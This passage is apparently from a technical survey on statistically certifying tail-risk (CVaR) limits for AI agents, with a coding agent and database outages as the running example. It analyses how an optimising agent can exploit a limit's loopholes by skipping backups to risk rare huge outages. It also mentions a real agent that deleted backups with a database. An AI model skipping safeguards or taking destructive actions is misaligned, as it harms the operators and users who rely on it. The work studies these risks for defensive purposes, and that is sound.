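Exact calculation is infeasible for most neural-network policies, so researchers sometimes verify a narrower property. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* trains a small network to steer a robot past eight obstacles in a simulated 10-by-10-metre arena. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle costs 1, and training aims for a CVaR of at most 10 over the worst 10% of runs. After training, the verification tool POLAR examines the network at the states the robot visited in recorded runs.

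At each state, POLAR assumes that every observed value may be wrong by up to 0.01, and calculates a range guaranteed to contain every speed and turning rate the network could then choose. The tool proves only this range. The next stage picks nine combinations from the range and simulates each for one control interval. If none brings the robot too close to an obstacle, the state counts as safe. The paper acknowledges that this method tests samples one step at a time and does not prove that the moving robot stays safe.

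This test classed 99.1% of the states as safe, compared with 97.4% for a method that limits the average cost. That method had a lower average cost (1.17 against 1.52) but more collisions (4.0% against 1.7%). The test, unlike the average cost, therefore ranked the two methods in the same order as their collision rates.

The share of safe states is a much less informative measure of a whole run's risk, because a run can contain hundreds of states and a single bad one may be enough for a collision. Even in the new method's runs that ended in a collision, 94.4% of the states passed. On a physical robot, the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0% over 500 trials, while the share of safe states stayed almost the same, at 99.2%.

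The CVaR limit remains unverified, and the training method may not enforce it. The method raises the penalty weight when the estimated quantile plus the average cost exceeds 10, whereas the CVaR formula adds 1/α times the average excess over the quantile. A policy that costs 100 in 5% of runs and nothing otherwise has a quantile of 0 and an average cost of 5, so the method would relax its penalty even though the policy's CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is 50.

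To prove the limit, a checker would have to follow the robot and the network together over runs of up to 300 steps. One way would be to show that no possible run costs more than 10. Otherwise the checker needs probabilities for the sensor errors and the obstacle positions, because a range of possible errors doesn't determine how often expensive runs occur.

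## Certifying a tail constraint from test runs

The calculations in the previous section require transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for a coding agent whose state is its whole transcript. An operator can still run the agent n times in a test environment and record the total costs c₁, …, c_n. If the runs are independent and follow the same distribution as later runs, the operator can compute a bound U from these costs and state with confidence 1 − δ that the CVaR is at most U. This means that if the operator repeated the whole test many times, U would fall below the true CVaR in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions.

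### From a sample to an upper bound

The CVaR of the sample can't serve as U, because the sample may contain too few of the rarest runs, or none. The operator has to add a margin. For costs between 0 and a known maximum b, the derivation takes three steps:

1. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far a sample can mislead. For δ up to 50%, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of runs that cost more than x exceeds the share in the sample by at most ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), for every cost level x at once.
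2. The average excess over a threshold z is the area under the curve P(C > x) between z and b. Raising the curve by ε adds at most ε(b − z) to this area, which is never more than εb.
3. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula divides the average excess by α. For every z, its true value is therefore at most its sample value plus εb/α, and the same holds for the minimum over z.

The result is

CVaR_α(C) ≤ CVaR_α(sample) + b·ε/α.

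The second step is wasteful when the best z is far above zero. Thomas and Learned-Miller proved a tighter bound in 2019, which Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, restate in full. It amounts to taking a fraction ε of the probability away from the cheapest runs in the sample, placing it at the maximum cost b, and computing the CVaR of the result. For ε below α,

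U = [ ε·b + (α − ε)·CVaR_{α−ε}(sample) ] / α.

If every test run costs half the maximum, this bound has half the margin of the simple one. If no test run costs anything, the two bounds are equal, so the improvement doesn't help with agents that rarely do harm.

### How many runs a limit of 20 takes

Let b = 10,000 minutes, α = 5% and δ = 5%. After 10,000 runs, ε is about 1.22% and the margin is 10,000 × 0.0122/0.05, or about 2,450 minutes. This is too large to certify a CVaR limit of 20 minutes, even if every test run had zero cost. Because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, reducing the margin to 20 minutes takes about 150 million runs.

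Now suppose the operator knows that a run costs 10,000 if it fails and 0 otherwise. If the failure probability p is at most 5%, the CVaR is 10,000p/0.05, so a limit of 20 allows a p of at most one in 10,000. If p were higher, the chance of n runs without a failure would be below 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. About 30,000 runs without a failure are therefore enough to certify the limit with 95% confidence, which is one five-thousandth of the number of runs above.

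A bound is still possible when costs can take more than two values. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures*, prove that if a quantity never exceeds b and the largest of n sampled values is m, its average is at most (1 − ε)m + εb, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 10,000, and 30,000 runs all have zero cost. Then m is 0 and b is 10,000, so taking ε as 0.01% shows with about 95% confidence that the average cost is at most 1. The CVaR of a non-negative cost is at most its average divided by α, so with α = 5% it is at most 20.

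The saving in runs arises because sampling error is smaller when the share being estimated is close to zero. Estimating the share of runs above some cost level to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 68 million runs if the true share is a half, and about 13 million if it is 5%. It takes only 30,000 if no run in the sample exceeds that level. The DKW inequality uses the same ε for every cost level, including one that half of all runs exceed, so the simple bound needs the largest of these sample sizes, and somewhat more because it holds exactly rather than approximately.

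Variance-dependent bounds lie in between. If at most 5% of runs exceed a threshold, the excess over it is zero in at least 95% of runs, which limits its variance. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use this in a learning algorithm. If the operator fixes such a threshold before the test, their error term gives a margin of about 1,150 after 10,000 runs instead of 2,450. They also prove that smaller tail fractions make learning harder for any algorithm. If the worst outcome has probability α under one option and slightly less under another, the two options produce almost the same data, but dividing by α magnifies the gap between their CVaRs.

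A test that allows no failures rejects many agents that meet the limit. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs has a CVaR of 10, half the limit, but only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent can fail at most about once in 285,000 runs. The operator can instead allow one failure, which raises the required number of runs to about 47,000 if each run costs either 0 or 10,000. The operator has to choose the number of runs and allowed failures before testing, because extending the test whenever it goes badly and stopping once the count looks good means the result no longer has 95% confidence.

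### Why the maximum has to be known

An agent that costs H minutes with probability 1 in 100,000 per run, and nothing otherwise, has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 test runs at no cost. Its CVaR at α = 5% is H/5,000, which is 2,000 minutes if H is ten million and grows without limit as H does. Any procedure that certifies a finite bound on CVaR after 30,000 runs at no cost would wrongly certify some agent of this kind about 74% of the time. Longer testing doesn't remove the problem, because the loss could be rarer and larger. The operator needs either a maximum cost or an assumption about how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger.

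This doesn't apply to a quantile limit, because whether the limit is met doesn't depend on how far the worst runs exceed it. If none of 59 runs costs more than 20, the operator can be 95% confident that at most 5% of runs do. The table shows how many zero-cost runs are enough to certify each of four limits when b = 10,000 and δ = 5%.

| Limit | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Quantile at most 20, α = 5% | 59 |
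| CVaR at most 20, α = 5% | about 30,000 |
| CVaR at most 10, α = 0.1% | about 3 million |
| Entropic risk at most 10, θ = 0.0014 | over 200 million |

The last two are the limits set in earlier sections to keep the chance of a 10,000-minute outage to at most one in a million. The entropic limit is harder to certify because it is stricter than that target requires. An agent with no other costs meets it only if the chance of such an outage is below about one in 70 million.

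The maximum has to come from somewhere other than the test results. *Robustness Starts with the Objective* (Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on it. The paper uses a language model to write short programs for tasks such as packing virtual machines onto servers, and compares each new program with an existing one on the same workloads. The cost is the new program's result minus the existing one's, so a positive value means the new program did worse. A program is certified if an upper bound on the CVaR of this difference over the worst 5% of workloads is below zero. The average difference is then negative too. Because CVaR is subadditive, the gap between the program's cost and the best possible cost also has a smaller CVaR than the existing program's gap, and showing this doesn't require computing the best possible cost.

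Their bound is another form of Thomas and Learned-Miller's, computed at 99% confidence with about 28,000 test workloads for most tasks. With that many workloads, each unit of the maximum regression M adds about 0.18 to the bound. For some tasks, a program can compute both solutions and keep the better one, so M is 0 and unseen workloads add nothing to the bound. In a server-placement task, two of the five programs lacked this safeguard, and the best available M was 134,000. All five had a negative CVaR in the test, but the method certified only three, and the highest upper bound was 372% of the existing program's average cost. Across seven tasks, the method certified 24 of 35 programs.

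Karimi and colleagues worked out each M by hand from the program's code and the limits on its workloads. In one task they used dynamic programming to find the greatest possible loss on any valid sequence of requests. Their statistical certificate therefore depends on a small worst-case proof. Nobody can analyse a language-model agent's code in this way, so the maximum would have to come from its environment. Suppose backups guarantee that the company can restore any service within an hour, and that a run can cause only one outage. Then b = 60 instead of 10,000, the simple bound reaches a margin of 20 after about 5,400 runs, and 179 runs without any cost are enough. For many operators, speeding up recovery may be a cheaper way to get a certificate than more testing. But the guarantee must hold whatever the agent does, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups along with the database.

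### Filters for language models

Conformal methods treat the model as a black box and tune a decision rule on past examples so that the rule's errors stay within a chosen limit. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to toxic responses. A program generates several responses to each prompt, scores their toxicity, and discards those that score above a threshold. If none remains, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero harm.

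To set the threshold, one collects human ratings for the responses to n sample prompts. At each threshold, the loss on a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses that pass. Lowering the threshold never increases this loss, so the method starts from the strictest setting and relaxes it as long as an upper confidence bound on the CVaR stays within the limit. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scores disagree badly with the human ratings, but the filter then discards more good responses.

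The main version takes its confidence bound from a normal approximation. The theorem for this version holds only in the limit as n goes to infinity, although the introduction claims finite-sample guarantees. It also assumes a continuous distribution of losses, which is doubtful for a filter that produces a loss of exactly zero whenever it rejects everything. Two alternatives, one of them based on the DKW inequality, hold for finite samples but are more conservative. In an experiment with 10,000 prompts and a small Llama 2 model, all three kept the CVaR of held-out prompts within the limit, and the normal approximation discarded the fewest responses. A toxicity classifier scored responses in place of the human raters, and the smallest tail tested was the worst 10% of prompts, or about 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts.

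The approximation fails for very rare harm because its margin is based on the spread of the sample. About 90% of samples of 1,000 runs from agent C contain no outage. Such a sample has no spread, so the margin is zero and agent C passes any limit, although the procedure's nominal error rate is 5%.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026), by the same four researchers, drops the assumption of independent data and lets an opponent choose each loss after seeing the current threshold. The algorithm tightens the threshold after bad rounds and relaxes it after good ones, while a second update estimates z in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The CVaR of the losses over T rounds then exceeds the limit by at most C/√T, for some constant C.

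This guarantee covers only past losses and doesn't bound the risk of the next run. In a series of 10,000 runs, a single outage of 10,000 minutes gives a realised CVaR of exactly 20 at α = 5%, so an operator could meet the limit and still suffer the outage. The guarantee is also slow to take effect. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the constants in the proof make C about 114 for the worst 5%. The bound is therefore uninformative for the first 13,000 rounds, and it takes more than three billion rounds to reach a margin of 20 on a scale of 10,000. Performance was much better in a simulated portfolio of shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, where the CVaR stayed close to its limit, with modest rises during crises.

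The algorithm also needs a setting that makes the loss as small as possible, and it has to observe the loss in every round. A chatbot can meet the first requirement by declining to answer, but a coding agent halfway through moving a database may have no harmless way to stop.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple margin; Thomas and Learned-Miller | CVaR of future runs, for any n | independent runs, known maximum |
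| Akella and colleagues | the same, with a small margin if the largest observed cost is small | independent runs, known maximum |
| Chen and colleagues (2025), main version | CVaR on future prompts, as n grows without limit | independent prompts, bounded and continuous losses |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | CVaR of realised losses, up to C/√T | bounded losses, a safe setting, feedback in every round |

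### A procedure for companies

Even a correct formula gives a misleading certificate if the operator chooses the loss or the limit after seeing the results. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose READY, a procedure for deciding whether a company can deploy an agent on a particular kind of work. It evaluates the agent together with a rule for when a human reviews its output. It requires a minimum success rate, with an optional CVaR limit for work where some failures are much worse than others.

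The operator chooses the review rule on one set of cases and freezes it. Before looking at results on a second, held-out set, the operator must also fix the loss function, tail level, limit and confidence level. The agent qualifies only if an upper confidence bound on the CVaR is within the limit. If the tail contains too few cases for a precise enough bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the operator may not relax the limit to avoid it. Changing the review rule afterwards requires a fresh set of cases.

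Each of these claims covers one agent and one limit. If a company tests twenty agents that are all just over the limit, it should expect about one to pass at δ = 5%. Dividing δ by twenty corrects for this and only doubles the clean runs each agent needs, from 30,000 to 60,000. Counting only independent cases matters more. Chatrath and colleagues don't treat repeated runs of the same task as independent, and they keep cases from the same patient or customer together. If an operator reaches 30,000 clean runs by repeating 300 tasks a hundred times each, only the 300 tasks are independent. The agent could still always fail on up to 1% of all tasks, so the CVaR bound is about 2,000 minutes instead of 20.

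READY's weak point is how it computes the upper bound. The reference procedure is a *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the test results, with replacement, and takes a high percentile of their CVaRs. If no test case had a loss, none of the new samples has one either, and the bound is zero. Agent C would again pass easily, unless the operator invoked the "insufficient evidence" verdict. READY does require a report of how many cases contribute to the tail, but it sets no minimum. A bound based on a known maximum loss would be safer. The case study, an audit of patient records, held out 375 cases. If none of them had any loss, such a bound would show only that the CVaR over the worst 5% is at most about 16% of the maximum loss.

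### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Engineers who design sea walls have the same shortage of data, since they plan for floods larger than any on record. Their usual tool is extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, once a threshold u is high enough, the amounts by which costs exceed it approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

P(C − u > y | C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

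Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and the shape parameter ξ determines how heavy the tail is. A negative ξ means that costs have a finite maximum, ξ = 0 gives exponential decay, and for ξ of 1 or more the CVaR is infinite. Below 1, a fitted tail gives the CVaR for fractions α smaller than the share of runs above u:

CVaR_α = u + (VaR_α − u + σ)/(1 − ξ).

An assumption about the tail's shape replaces the known maximum, and the estimated CVaR is very sensitive to that shape. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test runs exceed u, the fitted σ is 10 and the fitted ξ is 0.4. With so few exceedances, a 95% confidence interval for ξ runs from roughly 0.13 to 0.67. The data are therefore compatible with both ξ = 0.2 and ξ = 0.6, but at α = 0.01% the CVaR is about 107 above u in the first case and about 640 above it in the second.

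A larger sample would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help if large losses have different causes from small ones. Floods of every size come from rain and tides, but a coding agent's one-minute outages may come from restarting servers and its week-long outages from deleting databases. In that case, the durations of a thousand restarts couldn't be used to estimate how often it deletes a database. The method suits agents B and C even less, because nearly all their runs cost exactly zero, which leaves no series of smaller losses to fit.

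Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly avoid this difficulty in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a harmful response instead of waiting for one to occur. This estimate can be informative even when the probability is tiny. The largest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, and they extrapolated this trend to predict rare behaviours at up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and choosing power-seeking actions.

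For an operator with access to the model's output probabilities, this is a much better use of a limited test than counting failures. It could show that an agent came close to deleting a database in a run where it didn't. But the method gives a forecast, not an upper bound with a stated confidence, so it can't replace the certificate. It also predicts how often a behaviour occurs, not its cost, and someone has to name the behaviour in advance. Extending it to a run of 100 commands would require estimating the probability of whole sequences of actions and server responses.

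## How an optimising agent uses the room a tail constraint leaves

A certificate shows that an agent's costs are within the limit, but not what kind of harm remains. Training searches for the compliant policy with the highest reward. If harmful shortcuts earn reward, the search favours the harm that the limit restricts least.

### How large a disaster each limit allows

Suppose a run costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise. A quantile limit of 0 at α = 5% allows any L if p is 5% or less.

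If a run has cost L with probability p, where p is at most α, and zero cost otherwise, its CVaR is the average cost, pL, divided by α. A CVaR limit of 20 at α = 5% therefore requires pL ≤ 1. This allows a loss of 10,000 with probability one in 10,000, or a loss of a million with probability one in a million.

For entropic risk, E[exp(θC)] = 1 − p + p·exp(θL). Requiring (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)] ≤ d and solving for L gives

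L ≤ (1/θ) log( 1 + (exp(θd) − 1)/p ).

With θ = 0.01 and d = 20, the entropic constraint permits a loss of up to about 770 if the disaster has a probability of one in 10,000, and up to about 1,230 if the probability is one in a million. Making the disaster ten times rarer adds about 230 to the permitted loss, whereas under CVaR it multiplies the permitted loss by ten.

Suppose the coding agent earns one point for each minute of work it saves, and can take one of two shortcuts. Restarting a server without checking who is using it saves 3 minutes and causes a 20-minute outage in 5% of runs. Changing the database without a backup saves 10 minutes and causes a 10,000-minute outage in one run out of 10,000. Each shortcut causes 1 minute of outage on average and has a CVaR of 20 minutes, which is the whole CVaR limit. The best policy under that limit skips the backup, because doing so saves more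 time. An entropic limit of 20 allows the restart, which has an entropic risk of 1.1, but forces the agent to make the backup, because skipping it has an entropic risk of 9,079.

Under the CVaR limit, the agent should prefer the shortcut that earns the most reward per expected minute lost, however long the outage is. If skipping the backup saved only 2 minutes, the agent would take the restart shortcut instead, so a CVaR limit doesn't itself push an agent towards large disasters. A quantile limit comes closer to doing so, because the agent should then compare reward per unit of probability, and a larger disaster uses up no more of the limit than an equally likely smaller one.

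### Investors under a quantile limit

Economists studied this kind of behaviour first. In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) asked how an investor trades when the probability that final wealth falls below a floor must be at most α. Their investor is risk-averse, so each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The market is complete, so the investor can arrange a separate payoff for every possible outcome. The limit applies once, to the probability as calculated at the start.

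A dollar that arrives in a market crash costs more, relative to its probability, than one that arrives in a boom. The investor therefore insures the bad outcomes that are cheaper to insure, raising wealth in them to exactly the floor, and leaves the most expensive ones, with a total probability of α, uninsured. Paying for the insurance leaves the investor with less wealth in all other outcomes, including the crash.

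In one of their numerical cases, an investor with logarithmic utility starts with wealth of 1 and may end below 0.9 with probability at most 1%. Their formulas imply that without this limit, the investor would end below 0.9 about 28% of the time. In the worst 1% of outcomes, the investor has at most 0.45 left without the limit and at most 0.40 with it. The limit therefore makes ending below 0.9 much rarer but makes the worst losses larger. An investor who is close to missing the 0.9 floor may also buy more stock than an unrestricted investor would, to try to reach it.

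Basak and Shapiro proposed limiting the expected loss below the floor instead, with each loss weighted by the market price of the outcome in which it occurs. The investor then keeps more in the worst outcomes than without any limit. They thought this would also hold if losses were weighted by probability alone, which is closer to CVaR, but their formula for that case puts wealth below the unrestricted level once an outcome is expensive enough. *Risk management with weighted VaR* (Wei, 2018) finds that limits on VaR and on expected shortfall (CVaR) both allow investors to incur larger losses when losses occur. According to *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model*, the problem is milder when prices can jump, because investors then buy more insurance.

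### Traders who don't bear their losses

Basak and Shapiro's investor at least dislikes large losses. A trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and a reputation, however much the bank lost. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, model such a trader with an *S-shaped* utility function, under which further losses matter less and less as they grow. They prove that in many standard market models, an expected-shortfall limit doesn't reduce the utility that the trader can achieve at all. The proof constructs a bet:

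1. The trader gains k in almost every outcome and loses M in the very worst ones, which have a total probability p below α.
2. The limit d allows M = (αd + (α − p)k)/p. With α = 5%, d = 20 and k = 100, that is about 6/p, or six million when p is one in a million.
3. The trader is in effect selling insurance against the worst outcomes. The expected payout pM stays near 6 as p shrinks, but in these markets the price per unit of expected payout grows without limit. For a small enough p, the proceeds pay for the gain k on any budget.
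4. If the trader's dislike of a loss grows like its square root, the possible loss of six million lowers expected utility by only about 0.002. This falls to zero as p does.

The trader can then repeat the construction with a larger k.

In a follow-up, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), Armstrong and Brigo drop the assumption of a complete market and trace the failure to positive homogeneity, the property that doubling a position doubles its risk. Suppose a bet gains 10 with probability 99.9% and loses 490 otherwise. The worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 0.1% that lose 490 and another 4.9% that gain 10, so the CVaR is 0. It is still 0 if the trader makes the bet a thousand times larger and could lose 490,000.

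They searched for free positions of this kind among real S&P 500 options, using buying and selling prices from one week in February 2014. Under both their probability models, such positions existed every day at all tail fractions above 0.39%, including the 2.5% that bank regulators use. The search assumed that a trader could buy unlimited quantities at the listed prices, and repeating one simulation sometimes changed the smallest workable fraction considerably. In a market where returns are normally distributed, they consider such positions unrealistic at α = 1%.

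Applying the limit continually helps in some markets. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) models a risk manager who recalculates VaR or expected shortfall at every moment, assuming the trader will hold the current position for a short time. In a standard model with one stock and one bond, a strict enough limit restrains the trader by capping the size of the position. If the trader can also buy derivatives, an expected-shortfall limit fails again, because the trader can keep renewing a bet with a tiny chance of a huge loss. A coding agent can make a similar bet whenever a single command has a small chance of deleting a database, so checking the CVaR of each command at α = 5% would leave the agent the same room as before.

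### How far the theory carries over

Like the trader, who is indifferent to large losses, an agent that maximises reward under a separate cost limit has no reason to avoid a cost that the limit allows, unless that cost also reduces its reward. Basak and Shapiro's result would apply to an agent with limited time that gives up its precautions against the worst disasters to prevent enough small outages to meet a quantile limit.

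A CVaR constraint prevents the unlimited bets if the operator records harm as a non-negative cost, separate from useful work. Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, show that a position that can only lose always becomes unacceptable under expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) when scaled up enough, but may not if gains can offset the losses. VaR can miss the losses in both cases. In the example above, counting only the loss of 490 gives a CVaR of 9.8, and making the bet a thousand times larger raises this to 9,800. An operator who subtracts useful work from harm before applying CVaR loses this protection.

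An agent with a trading account would face the market's prices, but it is much less clear that other agents face anything similar. Nobody pays a coding agent a premium that keeps rising as the disasters it risks become rarer, and the outages it causes have some maximum length. However, precautions such as backups and second reviews take time in every run and rarely prevent anything, so skipping them could well earn a lot of reward per expected minute lost.

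The theory also assumes that the optimiser knows the probabilities, but the training runs may contain no example of a rare disaster, as with agent C. The shortcut that causes the disaster then appears to add no risk, whether the limit is on a quantile, CVaR or entropic risk. Training can therefore produce the behaviour that the theory predicts without the agent weighing any probabilities, and a stricter risk measure won't prevent this unless the data or the model include the disaster.

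### Experiments with learning agents

No published experiment appears to have tested the central prediction directly, by training a reward-maximising agent under a CVaR limit and letting it choose between frequent small harm and rare large harm. The nearest evidence comes from hedging, where CVaR is the objective and there is no separate reward.

François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, trained neural networks to protect the seller of a three-month stock option. They measured the profit from the difference between each network's trades and those of delta hedging, the textbook method. When training minimised the average loss over the worst 50% or more of outcomes, the networks largely stopped hedging and speculated. The difference earned about 1.37 on average, on an option that sold for 3.16, with a high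 potential for extreme losses. When training used only the worst 15%, 10% or 5% of outcomes, the networks' trades closely followed delta hedging (a rank correlation of 0.94 to 0.97), and the difference lost money on average. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) also found no sign of such speculation at 5%.

These results count against the idea that any agent trained on CVaR will exploit it. They don't refute Armstrong and Brigo, whose trader has a different objective and treats CVaR only as a limit. Also, the networks could trade only in the simulated markets, which may not have offered a bet that exploits CVaR.

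Robot experiments show that a trained policy can meet a limit on average cost while its tail cost exceeds that limit, but they don't show that optimisation drives policies towards this outcome. In *BCPPO* (2026), 18 of 175 trained policies met the limit on average but had a CVaR above it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to set CVaR limits at several tail fractions. *Adjusted Expected Shortfall* (Burzoni, Munari and Wang, 2020) gives an example of two normally distributed losses that both average about 1.33 over the worst 1% of outcomes. Over the worst 0.25%, they average about 1.39 and 1.55, so a second limit there can accept one and reject the other. For daily returns on two American share indices from 1999 to 2020, the paper's two-level measure mostly agreed with ordinary expected shortfall but was visibly higher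 in the crises of 2000, 2008 and 2020.

Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari (2018), in *Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions*, do something similar with quantiles by setting a maximum probability for each size of loss. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) extends the idea to other families of measures.

Another option is *second-order stochastic dominance*, which requires the agent's CVaR to be no higher than a benchmark's at every tail fraction. The benchmark might be the engineers who previously did the work. Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting the average of a function that grows faster than the loss, such as its square. They prove that, under modest conditions on the market, such a limit does restrain a trader with limited liability.

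The table shows the largest loss L that each limit allows at four probabilities. The three CVaR limits are 20 at α = 5%, 200 at 0.1% and 2,000 at 0.001%. The benchmark is a team that causes a 10,000-minute outage in one run out of 100,000 and no other harm.

| Limit | p = 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile 0, α = 5% | any | any | any | any |
| CVaR 20, α = 5% | 20 | 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
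| Three CVaR limits | 20 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Average square at most 400 | 89 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Entropic 20, θ = 0.01 | 169 | 770 | 1,230 | 1,690 |
| Dominance over the benchmark | 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

All four remedies rule out the missing backup. With several CVaR limits, the permitted loss again grows in proportion to 1/p once p is below the smallest tail fraction. The entropic limit is the strictest for very rare disasters but allows a 169-minute outage in 5% of runs, so an operator would want to combine it with a CVaR limit. Dominance is the only one with a fixed maximum, but that maximum depends on the benchmark. If the engineers could have deleted the database, the agent may do so too, though no more often. The operator also has to know the benchmark's tail, and dominance is hard enough to enforce in training that the language-model work described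 earlier used a weaker condition.

Stricter limits take more runs to train for and to certify. If costs can reach 10,000, certifying the CVaR limit of 2,000 at α = 0.001% takes about 1.5 million test runs, all with zero cost, compared with 30,000 for the limit of 20 at 5%. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, estimating CVaR at 0.001% takes 5,000 times as many runs as estimating it at 5% with the same relative precision.

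How much reward the agent gives up depends on the task. In the shortcut example, the agent can still skip the server check under every remedy except dominance, so it still saves 3 minutes when it makes the backup, down from 10. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stronger or tail-aware constraint on a simulated robot that has to reach goals among many hazards, with a cost limit of 25. As the penalties grew, the robot's return fell to nearly zero, while the cost of its worst tenth of runs still averaged more than about 130. In two simulated running and hopping tasks, several methods, including ordinary training on average cost with a lower limit, brought the tail within the limit without a collapse in return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled when runs that are both safe and productive are common, and that such runs were rare in the hazard task.

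A hard cap on cost is the only remedy that bounds the loss at every probability without a benchmark. Hardly any useful agent can meet such a cap as a condition on its policy, because it is a worst-case limit. An operator can instead build the cap into the environment, for example with backups that the agent has no permission to delete. If no run can then cost more than 60 minutes, a CVaR limit of 20 minutes at α = 5% still allows a 60-minute outage in one run out of 60, and an optimiser may well cause outages that often. Building in the cap takes engineering work, and the agent can no longer do tasks that require the withheld permissions.

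## What a verified tail constraint assumes

Setting several tail limits, or building a cap into the environment, leaves an optimising agent less room for rare disasters. But a proof that the agent meets such limits is still a statement about a mathematical model. Suppose a checker proves that the coding agent's CVaR is at most 10 minutes at α = 1%. In the model, a 10,000-minute outage then has a probability of at most one in 100,000 per run, by the bound αd/t. For the same to hold on the company's real servers, four premises have to be true:

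1. The recorded cost of a run is at least as high as the harm it does.
2. The modelled run lasts until all of its harm has occurred.
3. The deployed agent follows the policy that the checker verified.
4. The world model gives harmful runs about the right probabilities.

If all four are true, the conclusion follows. The fourth is the hardest to establish, and much of the dispute over verified AI safety is about whether it holds.

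### The cost and the harm

A cost measured in minutes of lost service omits many kinds of harm. An agent that copies customer records to a public server while it repairs a fault causes no downtime, so the run has a cost of 0 whatever the value of α. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable proxy for harm can track it well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a system optimises against the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Tail constraints are especially vulnerable to this because the proxy has to be right about the worst runs, which people have seen least often.

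The best reply is that the recorded cost can be inaccurate as long as it is at least as large as the harm in every run. CVaR, the quantile and entropic risk are all monotone, so a limit on the cost is then also a limit on the harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a supporter's defence of the proposal, argues similarly that a specification can mark out situations the system must not enter without describing everything people value. The operator could assign a cost of 10,000 to any transfer of customer data out of the company's network, whether or not it does damage. This rules out some useful work, and somebody still has to anticipate data leaks.

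Some overstatement is harmless. If the agent starts work during an outage, charging it for every further minute includes downtime that would have happened anyway. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a narrower definition, under which an action causes harm only if the outcome is worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better outcome. This definition needs a model of what would have happened otherwise, so it relies more on the fourth premise.

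### The horizon

A run ends when the agent reports that it has finished, but some harm comes later. Suppose the agent always deletes the backups to free disk space, and in 1% of cases the company later loses its database, at a cost of 10,000 minutes. A model that stops at the end of the run leaves out this cost. The operator can add a final charge that depends on the state in which the agent leaves the servers, but charging the average later cost isn't enough. That would add 100 minutes to every run and give a CVaR of 100 minutes, while the true CVaR at α = 1% is 10,000 minutes. To be safe, the charge has to be an upper bound on the later harm.

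Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Such short checks do limit the CVaR of a whole run, though more loosely than one might expect. Suppose the checker confirms, at the start of each of ten stretches, that the CVaR of the coming stretch is at most 1. The situation at each check is random, and the example of a coin toss between two policies showed that mixing can raise the CVaR.

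If costs are non-negative, mixing can at most double the limit. Outcomes above 1 contribute at most α to the average cost of the stretch in every situation, so setting z = 1 in z + E[(C − z)⁺]/α gives at most 2 for the mixture. The CVaR of a sum is at most the sum of the CVaRs, so the CVaR of the whole run is at most 20.

### The policy

A proof no longer applies if the agent re-plans midway or loses its record of past cost, as earlier sections explained. It also stops applying when a vendor replaces the language model with a newer one. A direct proof about a language model's behaviour may be impossible. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools. Treating its floating-point arithmetic as exact would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant.

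Supporters reply that the proof can be about something smaller than the network. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a verifier that approves the system's outputs before they take effect, so it doesn't matter how the network produced them. For the coding agent, a simple program could track the remaining allowance and refuse any command whose highest possible cost exceeds it. The proof then covers the policy of the agent and the program together, and it still holds if the language model is replaced. But the program needs a reliable upper bound on the cost of each command, which has to come from the world model.

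### How much model error a CVaR limit covers

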